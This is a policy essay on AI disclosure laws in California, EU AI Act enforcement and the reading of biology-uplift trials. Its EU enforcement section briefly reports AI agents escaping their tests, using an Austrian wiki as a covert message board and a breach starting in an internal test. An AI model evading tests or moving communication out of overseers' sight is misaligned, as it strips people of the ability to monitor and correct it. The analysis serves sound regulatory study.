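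The majority applied intermediate scrutiny to these reports without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test would have been enough. It accepted that California has substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions. Intermediate scrutiny also required evidence that reporting does some good, and the state had studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

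Lawyers disagree about whether the majority also accepted preventing misleading claims as a third interest. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* says it did. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says it did not, because nothing in the record showed that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

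Scope 3 reports fared worse because they concern the conduct of other people and businesses. A carmaker, for example, would have to count the exhaust from its customers' cars. The majority held that such figures are too remote from a company's own operations and its dealings with investors to be commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny. Companies would often have to rely on industry averages, which may be inaccurate, and California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The majority also thought the state could encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates, although the same judges rejected state estimates when the business groups proposed them as an alternative to Scope 1 and 2 reports. The stricter test probably explains much of the difference, because it leaves a state less room to choose compulsory reports over a gentler method.

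SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. To write its report, a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and decide how climate change should influence its strategy. The majority regarded these as subjective judgments on a politically contested issue. It held that California could encourage voluntary reporting and could regulate emissions directly.

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to the National Law Review, he argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. He has a point, since some investor will be interested in almost anything a company does. But the majority relied on more than investors' interest, stressing that the information was also factual and concerned the company's own operations.

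Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports the day after the ruling. The district court must now decide whether it can remove Scope 3 and keep the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the whole law could become unenforceable, although SB 253 contains a clause meant to prevent that. The deadline for requesting a rehearing was 23 November, unless the court extended it. As of 18 November, the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no request.

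### Training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system that Californians can use. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argued that the law compels speech and discriminates against the company's views, that publishing trade secrets destroys its property, and that the law is too vague. The speech claim matters most to other disclosure laws, because a broad ruling on it could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE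 Act and Illinois's SB 315.

In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction in *X.AI v. Bonta*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his order. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence its models' output by exposing their training data, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He regarded the required data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions may want to know whether a developer used medical data.

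Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries met the *Zauderer* conditions, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win. He had too little evidence to say whether the summaries help customers make important decisions. At this stage, the lack of evidence counted against xAI, because a company that asks for an injunction has to show that it will probably succeed.

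California could have more trouble later in the case. Bernal noted that consumers' curiosity generally doesn't justify compelling speech, and that further litigation might show that the summaries are of little use. The state could prepare by finding out whether hospitals, schools or other customers read them.

On appeal, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which filed a brief with almost 30 co-signatories, want a more lenient test than the one Bernal applied. LASST argues, among other things, that public pressure to regulate AI shows that the state has an interest in the information. That pressure shows that many people want the information, but it is weak evidence that the information would help them.

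The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. The first is presumably the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). In that case, the court held that an Oregon law making drug companies disclose economic information about specific products regulates commercial speech, and again did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. The court had not ruled on xAI's appeal by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

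AB 2013 looks fairly safe under the climate ruling, since most of the twelve topics are facts about how the developer built its own product. But even if California wins under intermediate scrutiny, developers could still challenge other AI disclosure laws one by one, arguing each time that the state has not shown the disclosure is useful.

### Test scores and risk assessments

No court seems to have ruled on a duty to disclose the dangers of an AI model, so we can only infer how these cases would apply. The pass rates on the virus problems resemble an emissions figure because they describe something that has already happened, concern the developer's own product, and do not commit the developer to a view about the danger.

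An assessment of catastrophic risk is more like SB 261's climate-risk report. The developer has to predict how people will use the model and whether the safeguards will work. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their plans for managing the risk, much as SB 261 required companies to report their steps to reduce climate risk.

| What the developer has to disclose | Closest precedent | Test a court might apply |
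|---|---|---|
| Pass rates in a trial it has run | A company's own emissions | Intermediate scrutiny, or *Zauderer* |
| Sources and size of its training data | AB 2013 | Intermediate scrutiny, or *Zauderer* |
| Estimated misuse of products that other companies build on its model | Scope 3 emissions | Strict scrutiny |
| Chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, and plans to prevent this | Climate-risk reports | Strict scrutiny |
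| A notice telling users that its model is dangerous | The glyphosate label | At least intermediate scrutiny, if scientists disagree |

A state could probably make a developer publish its pass rates, but it would be harder to make the developer estimate the probability that its model will help cause an epidemic. This would be awkward for Jeffrey's view that scientists should publish probabilities.

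One argument against comparing SB 53 to SB 261 is that SB 53 requires AI developers to assess the risks their own products pose to other people, while SB 261 covers the risks a changing climate poses to the company itself. A risk assessment published with a new model gives customers information about something they can buy, as the drug-price disclosures do. The argument is weaker for SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use, because they can cover models that are not for sale. However, those summaries go only to state officials, and a court might see them as routine reports to a regulator.

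Courts may still apply strict scrutiny when a company has to write about its own product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The reports concerned the companies' own policies, but the judges treated them as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* quotes a passage explaining that the law made each company reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues". An AI developer could make the same objection to having to explain how much catastrophic risk it is willing to accept. California could reply that deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough is an engineering judgment. That seems right for how often testers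 got past a filter, but less so for what chance of an epidemic is acceptable.

Many AI developers already publish risk assessments in their system cards. If they do so voluntarily, a law requiring it may add little to their burden. California made a similar argument in the climate case. According to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*, the state pointed out that most large companies there already publish emissions and climate-risk reports to attract investors, but that these reports are inconsistent and unverified. This argument did not save SB 261, because the majority considered voluntary reporting a less restrictive alternative to the law. AI developers could therefore cite their own system cards as evidence that SB 53 is unnecessary.

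California could best answer by showing that developers leave alarming results out of their voluntary reports, since encouraging more such reports would not fix that problem. But the state would need proof, and according to Morrison Foerster, it failed to prove the equivalent claim about climate advertising. It could look for proof by comparing developers' internal test records with their system cards, if it had the power to obtain those records.

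California would also need evidence that AI disclosures reduce harm, similar to its studies of emissions reporting. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so researchers have had little time to measure its effects. They could check whether developers that must publish alarming pass rates add safeguards sooner than before. Such a study would help estimate the law's effectiveness, e, in the cost model.

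The size of the harm matters less in court than in the cost model. Under strict scrutiny, a larger harm makes the state's interest more compelling, but the state still has to show that its law is narrowly tailored. In the climate case, the majority was willing to assume that California's interests were compelling and still held that its Scope 3 rule would probably fail.

Legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts instead of predictions. They could require a developer to publish the number of volunteers, their scores, the marking rules and the safeguards that were switched on. They could also require it to state whether the result exceeded a limit in its own safety framework, which is a matter of fact even though the developer used its judgment to set the limit. But readers would have to work out the danger for themselves, and the report would not cover dangers that the developer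 had not tested for.

### A disputed health notice

A social media case from outside the Ninth Circuit shows how a court might treat a required public warning about AI models. A 2024 Colorado law required social media platforms to show users under 18 notices about how social media affects their health, for example after an hour on the platform in a day. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. In November 2025 a federal district judge granted a preliminary injunction in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, treating the health effects as scientifically disputed.

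A platform can measure how long a user has been on it, so a notice stating only that time would resemble an emissions figure. Colorado also wanted users to learn how that time might be affecting their brains, which is harder to establish. A law requiring chatbots to warn users about emotional dependence would face the same difficulty, but one requiring them to display the length of the conversation probably would not.

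### Restricting the model instead

The climate ruling treats regulating emissions directly as less restrictive than requiring companies to report on climate risk, although cutting emissions would usually cost a company far more than writing a report. As with glyphosate, the First Amendment makes it harder to require the report than to limit the pollution.

Courts usually uphold laws on ordinary business conduct if legislators could reasonably have believed the law would help, even if they had no data. Agencies may have to meet a stricter standard under their own statutes, as OSHA had to when it regulated benzene. But under the Constitution, a legislature might need less evidence to ban the release of a dangerous AI model than to make its developer publish a prediction about the danger. That does not make the ban wiser, because honest users would lose the model's benefits.

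This advantage disappears if releasing the model is itself speech. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download have the best case that it is. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers can read. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

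Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because no one can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. By the reasoning in the DVD case, a ban on publishing the weights of a model that helps novices culture viruses would face intermediate scrutiny at most, which would still require the government to have some evidence. Developers could raise the same issue about export controls like those on Mythos.

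A model that people can use only through a website raises a different issue, because the speech at stake is in its answers. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those answers. If it does, much will depend on what triggers the restriction. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's "Captive Audience" Meeting Ban on Hold* describes a California law that stops employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about politics or religion. The state argued that the law regulates conduct, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, because the law is triggered only when the employer communicates an opinion on those subjects. *9th Circ. Ruling Puts Other Captive Audience Bans At Risk* (MacDonald and Rosenquist, 2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous.

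By this reasoning, a ban on models that are good at persuading voters would probably count as a limit on speech, and a rule requiring developers to store their weights securely would not. A ban on the virus-coaching model is harder to classify, because the government would be restricting the model for the information it gives people, but its concern would be what they do with that information.

Even if a court applied a strict test to such a ban, it might not require concrete evidence of harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. The majority applied a demanding test but deferred to the government's view that any such help could support violence, reasoning that concrete evidence is often unavailable in matters of national security. If courts treated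 engineered viruses the same way, the government could restrict a model based on its own prediction. The developer might still have a constitutional right not to publish a prediction about the model's risks.

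## The EU AI Act: from documentation to market withdrawal

Under SB 53, California's officials may learn that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power both to investigate a model and to remove it from the market. Through its AI Office, the Commission can ask a developer for documents, test the model itself and ultimately require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Each step generally requires more evidence than the last, but the Act words the standard for withdrawal more loosely than those for some milder measures.

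### The triggers

The table shows the main rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

| Article | What the developer must do, or the Commission may do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developer documents the model and its test results, and publishes a summary of the training data | Putting any general-purpose model on the EU market |
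| 51 and 52 | Developer notifies the Commission, which treats the model as having "systemic risk" | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
| 55 | Developer tests the model, assesses and mitigates risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents | Systemic-risk status; the duty to mitigate covers "possible systemic risks" |
| 90 | Scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
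| 91 | Commission requests information | The information is "necessary" for assessing compliance |
| 92 | AI Office evaluates the model | Information from Article 91 "is insufficient", or the office is investigating systemic risks |
| 93(1)(b) | Commission requests mitigation measures | The evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(c) | Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" |

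A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread damage in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

The Commission may know very little about models without systemic risk. Pistillo and Stix point out that developers of these models must keep their test results up to date but only have to hand them over "upon request".

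The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send alerts to the Commission. The standard for an alert, given on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, is the weakest of the common legal standards, and an alert has correspondingly limited effects. The Commission may then use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", according to the copy of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's *Recital 163* gives investigations as an example of what should follow. The Commission can also request information without waiting for the panel or seeing any sign of danger. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, which implies that it may also investigate without one.

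### What a withdrawal requires

In the European Commission's *Article 93*, "serious and substantiated concern" is a condition only for mitigation measures, though people sometimes cite it as the test for taking a model off the market. Restriction, withdrawal and recall appear in a separate item, subject only to the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission can make a developer withdraw a model without the alarming evaluation it would need to make the developer add a safeguard. The recital that Springlex reproduces also ties mitigation to "identified systemic risks" and lists withdrawal separately.

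There may be a good reason not to make every restriction depend on an evaluation, because a developer could then protect its model by refusing to let anyone test it. Whatever a model can do, the Commission may also need to restrict it because the developer will not supply its documents.

The stricter wording probably still matters when the Commission seeks a recall because a model is dangerous. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure is allowed only if it is suitable for its purpose and no gentler measure would be enough. A recall is unnecessary if a safeguard would remove the danger, and the Commission can request a safeguard only if it has a serious and substantiated concern. Judges would therefore probably require at least that much evidence before accepting a recall, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

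The word "request" is also misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving a false answer or refusing access to the model.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted a faster route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence, at first sight, shows a breach of the Act. That is a fairly low standard of proof, but it applies to a breach and not to the danger itself. The Commission would find it easy to use this route against a developer that skipped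 its tests, but hard to use it against one that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

A developer could challenge such an order by arguing that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedural rules, and that a power to ban a model goes beyond procedure.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California and New York. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. Companies plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the Commission may hear about a model before anyone can test it.

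The developer can then present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risks. If the arguments are inconclusive, the model keeps its status, so the developer bears the burden of proof. The trial with 100 volunteers would not be enough, because it could not rule out a large effect on virus work and did not test for other risks, such as cyberattacks.

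Critics of the presumption object that it doesn't measure hazard. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ greatly in what they can do. The threshold also becomes outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, and a model with that ability could fall below the threshold. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, since a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one.

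This is all true, but like the threshold in SB 1047, the presumption only determines who has to investigate and report. The alternatives are worse at this stage, because regulators cannot test a model that does not exist yet and should not have to rely on a developer's guess about what it will be able to do. The Commission can also correct errors in both directions by accepting a rebuttal, changing the threshold, or designating a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

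This reply is weakest for small models, because their developers do not have to notify anyone or run the tests in Article 55. The panel would need to learn about the danger from outside researchers or users. The presumption is also more burdensome than a registration form, because the duties it triggers include spending on tests, security and safeguards. That spending raises K in the cost model, although K is still far below the cost of keeping a model off the market.

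### What developers must show before release

Article 55 leaves most of the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs must define tiers of risk and decide in advance which ones are acceptable. It then tests the model, allows a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures, and goes ahead only if it considers all the systemic risks acceptable. When it releases the model, it must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies this decision and explains what could invalidate the justification. The report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so officials can check some of the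 scoring.

The safety margin can decide how an ambiguous result is treated. If the developer's limit is a gap of 20 points on the virus problems, the measured gap of 18 points is acceptable by itself, but a safety margin of only three points would put the model over the limit. The Code does not set the limit or the exact margin, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report.

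The Code also requires testing by independent external testers, with some exceptions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described such testing as an obligation under the Act itself. But Article 55 requires evaluations without specifying who must do them, so a developer that has not signed the Code could dispute her reading.

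The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between the people in a company who oversee a risk, those who own it, those who support and monitor its management, and those who provide assurance. Assurance is useful for judging evidence because the manager who wants to release the model should not be the only person to decide whether the tests were good enough.

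### One model on the scale

Suppose the developer of the virus-coaching model plans to train it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer notifies the Commission, which now knows how much computation the model's training will take but nothing about what it can do in virology. The notification is still useful because the developer must now test the model for systemic risks.

The developer runs the trial with 100 volunteers, reports the 31 and 22 passes, and argues that the gap is below its limit and not statistically significant. Because the result concerns a particular model and danger, the panel would probably have reason to suspect a concrete risk, but it would be much harder to call the concern substantiated.

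The Commission can now ask for the volunteers' answers, the marking rules and the records of any other trials. Suppose its experts re-mark the borderline answers and count 33 passes with the model and 21 without it. By the same statistical test as before, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2 per cent of the time. Suppose the documents also show that the developer never tested whether its safeguards stop users who rephrase their questions. More documents cannot supply those test results, so the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation.

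The July regulation lets the Commission request extensive access to a model, including its weights and any level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Suppose independent experts repeat the trial with 200 people in each group and the safeguards switched on. In the group with the model 116 people pass, compared with 88 in the group without it, a gap of 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4 to 24). The Commission now has independent evidence that the released version helps novices with written problems. It is still uncertain whether they could also do the laboratory work, but the concern is arguably serious and substantiated.

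The AI Office may, but need not, then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to block detailed virology questions, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If the developer offers nothing, the Commission can request that it block those questions or restrict the model's availability.

The cost model helps with that choice. Suppose the filter costs 20 units and removes 60 per cent of the harm, while the restriction still costs 200 and removes 80 per cent. If the harm, H, is 1,000 units and its probability is 0.5, the filter has an expected net gain of 280 units and the restriction 200. Both are better than doing nothing, but the restriction is better than the filter only if the probability is above 0.9. If the harm is 100 times larger, the restriction is better at any probability above 0.009.

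The developer can keep selling the model throughout this process unless the Commission intervenes. That is a serious drawback if the evaluation takes months, and an interim order would be available only if the developer appeared to have broken the rules.

### Precaution in EU law

The Commission may act on a "concern" because EU law does not require full proof of danger before a protective measure. In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the Commission said the principle applies when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Regulators should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, review the measures as the science improves, and be able to decide who must produce the missing evidence.

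Under the communication, regulators can take precautions short of prohibition, such as funding research or informing the public about a possible danger. The Act's duties to test and report fit this description well, and they make the developer responsible for producing evidence.

The leading case on how much evidence a ban needs is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. Farmers were adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments,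 banned it as a feed additive anyway. Pfizer, the only producer in the world, sued over the ban.

The judges upheld the ban. They held that EU institutions need not wait until a risk is fully shown to be real and serious, but that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk and must have adequate support in the scientific data available at the time. The institutions could depart from the committee's conclusion if they gave scientific reasons of a comparable standard. The judges also held that regulators may not demand zero risk, so they cannot ban a product merely because nobody can prove it harmless. EU law is therefore less cautious than the minimax rule, which would ban a model however unlikely the danger.

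This standard is easier for a regulator to meet than the one in the benzene case, where OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Under the *Pfizer* test, a result can support a ban before anyone has been hurt, whereas Casado sees laboratory findings about AI as only hypotheticals. The trial with 100 volunteers is more than conjecture, but it would be a weak basis for a withdrawal when a larger trial could settle much of the doubt within months. The independent trial with 400 people would be a much stronger basis.

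A court weighing proportionality could ask for stronger evidence than in *Pfizer* before accepting the withdrawal of a widely used AI model. Farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, and its benefits were mainly economic, while the AI model may help doctors and researchers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access if needed once it could enforce the Act.

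The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) was already reporting on the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests are titled "Simple request for information", but developers of general-purpose models are legally obliged to answer them.

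One set of requests covered safety, including outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the others. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The requests did not depend on evidence that any particular model was dangerous, although many incidents were being reported by then.

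In September the Commission began to mention stronger measures. After a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models.

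The incidents exposed a weakness in the reporting duty. Euronext reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the incidents became public. OpenAI later reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when that report had arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and according to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

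On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the Commission also needs evidence from victims and outside researchers.

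The scientific panel helped write these questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention a formal alert. By early December the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation or restricted any model under the Act.

Some campaigners want the EU to move faster. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three organisations and several researchers and politicians call for the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a stronger argument for evaluating models than for withdrawing them. The Commission already has public evidence that agents escaped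 from their tests, but it still needs to know whether the models on sale in Europe could do the same and whether the new safeguards work. Withdrawal would also do little about the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, because a developer can still run a model that has been taken off the market.

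## What capability tests can prove: a biology trial and a time-horizon estimate

The Commission's powers and the disclosure duties in California and New York depend on test results that someone has to interpret. The hypothetical trial with 100 volunteers used written problems. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a larger trial in a laboratory, and its result is just as hard to base a decision on.

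### A trial in a real laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received training in the tasks.

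The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Staff marked the work without knowing which group it came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended but before learning who had used the models, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

On its main measure, completion of the core tasks, the trial provided no evidence that the models helped. Four of the 77 people with models completed these tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

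### What "no significant difference" leaves open

That doesn't show that there was no uplift. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. The observed completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent both with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

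Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial would therefore have found no significant difference 64 per cent of the time if the models had that effect, compared with about 95 per cent of the time if they had none. This makes a null result only weak evidence against the effect. Someone who gave the effect a probability of 0.5 before the trial should lower it only to about 0.40 after a null result. In the cost model, that person would still prefer the restriction to the label. Raising the power to 90 per cent would take roughly 440 people in each group.

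The models are also out of date. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. A better model would help if participants failed because the models gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they lacked skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether an experiment is going well.

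Some evidence now supports the second explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also found that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026. The trial is therefore better evidence about the models of mid-2025 than about any model a government might now want to restrict.

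### From an interval to a decision

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that people with the models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model and its starting assumptions. They put the probability that the models improved people's chances at 85.5 per cent.

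Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But a regulator needs a probability, and the pooled estimate provides one. A log-normal curve fitted to the interval gives a probability of about 85 per cent for any uplift. This is close to their own figure, so the curve should be a reasonable guide to the probability of larger effects. The table compares these probabilities with the thresholds in the cost model, where the label was worth ordering above 0.02 and the restriction was better than the label above about 0.28.

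| If the rule defines the hazard as | Probability | Best measure on the invented costs |
|---|---|---|
| Any uplift | 0.855 | Restriction |
| At least 1.5 times the success rate | 0.41 | Restriction |
| At least twice the success rate | 0.13 | Label |
| At least three times the success rate | 0.01 | Neither |

The same trial can therefore justify a restriction, a label or nothing, depending on how the rule defines the hazard. A law that refers only to "meaningful uplift" lets whoever applies it choose the definition.

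The table holds the harm at 1,000 units in every row, which is unrealistic, because a model that raises success rates by 5 per cent is much less dangerous than one that triples them. It would be better to let the harm grow with the uplift. If harm is proportional to uplift and a doubled success rate causes 1,000 units of harm, the average uplift of 42 per cent means an expected harm of 420 units. The expected net gain is then 136 units for the restriction and 40 units for the label.

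But doubling the success rate in the laboratory may not double the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of people who had predicted the trial's results. They thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Suppose the 1,000 units are the harm from that doubled likelihood, and harm is again proportional to uplift. A 42 per cent uplift then adds only 105 units. Ordering the label still yields a net gain of about 8 units, but the restriction yields a net loss of about 116. The forecasters were guessing, but anyone who bases a restriction on a laboratory result has to make a similar guess.

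### Why an earlier trial found more uplift

About nine months before the laboratory results came out, Anthropic had reported a much larger effect in the 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's trial, people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

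| | Anthropic's trial | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 8 to 10 | 76 and 77 |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions |
| Task | Write a plan | Do physical laboratory work |
| Main score | Average marks, with partial credit | Share who completed all three core tasks |
| With and without models | 63% and 25% | 5.2% and 6.6% |

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Anthropic acknowledges in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that a written test leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people and basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model.

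The scoring may matter as much as the task. Every participant in Anthropic's written trial made at least one critical error, so if the graders had passed only plans without critical errors, both groups would have scored zero and Anthropic would have found no uplift. In the laboratory trial, partial credit would have made the models look helpful. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models got that far, although the steps are not independent because nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones. The two trials therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, since both are consistent with models that help novices get further but help few of them finish.

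The better kind of score depends on the threat. Partial credit detects progress early, which suits a reporting duty. A count of complete successes measures the harm more closely, but it may stay near zero until a model is already dangerous.

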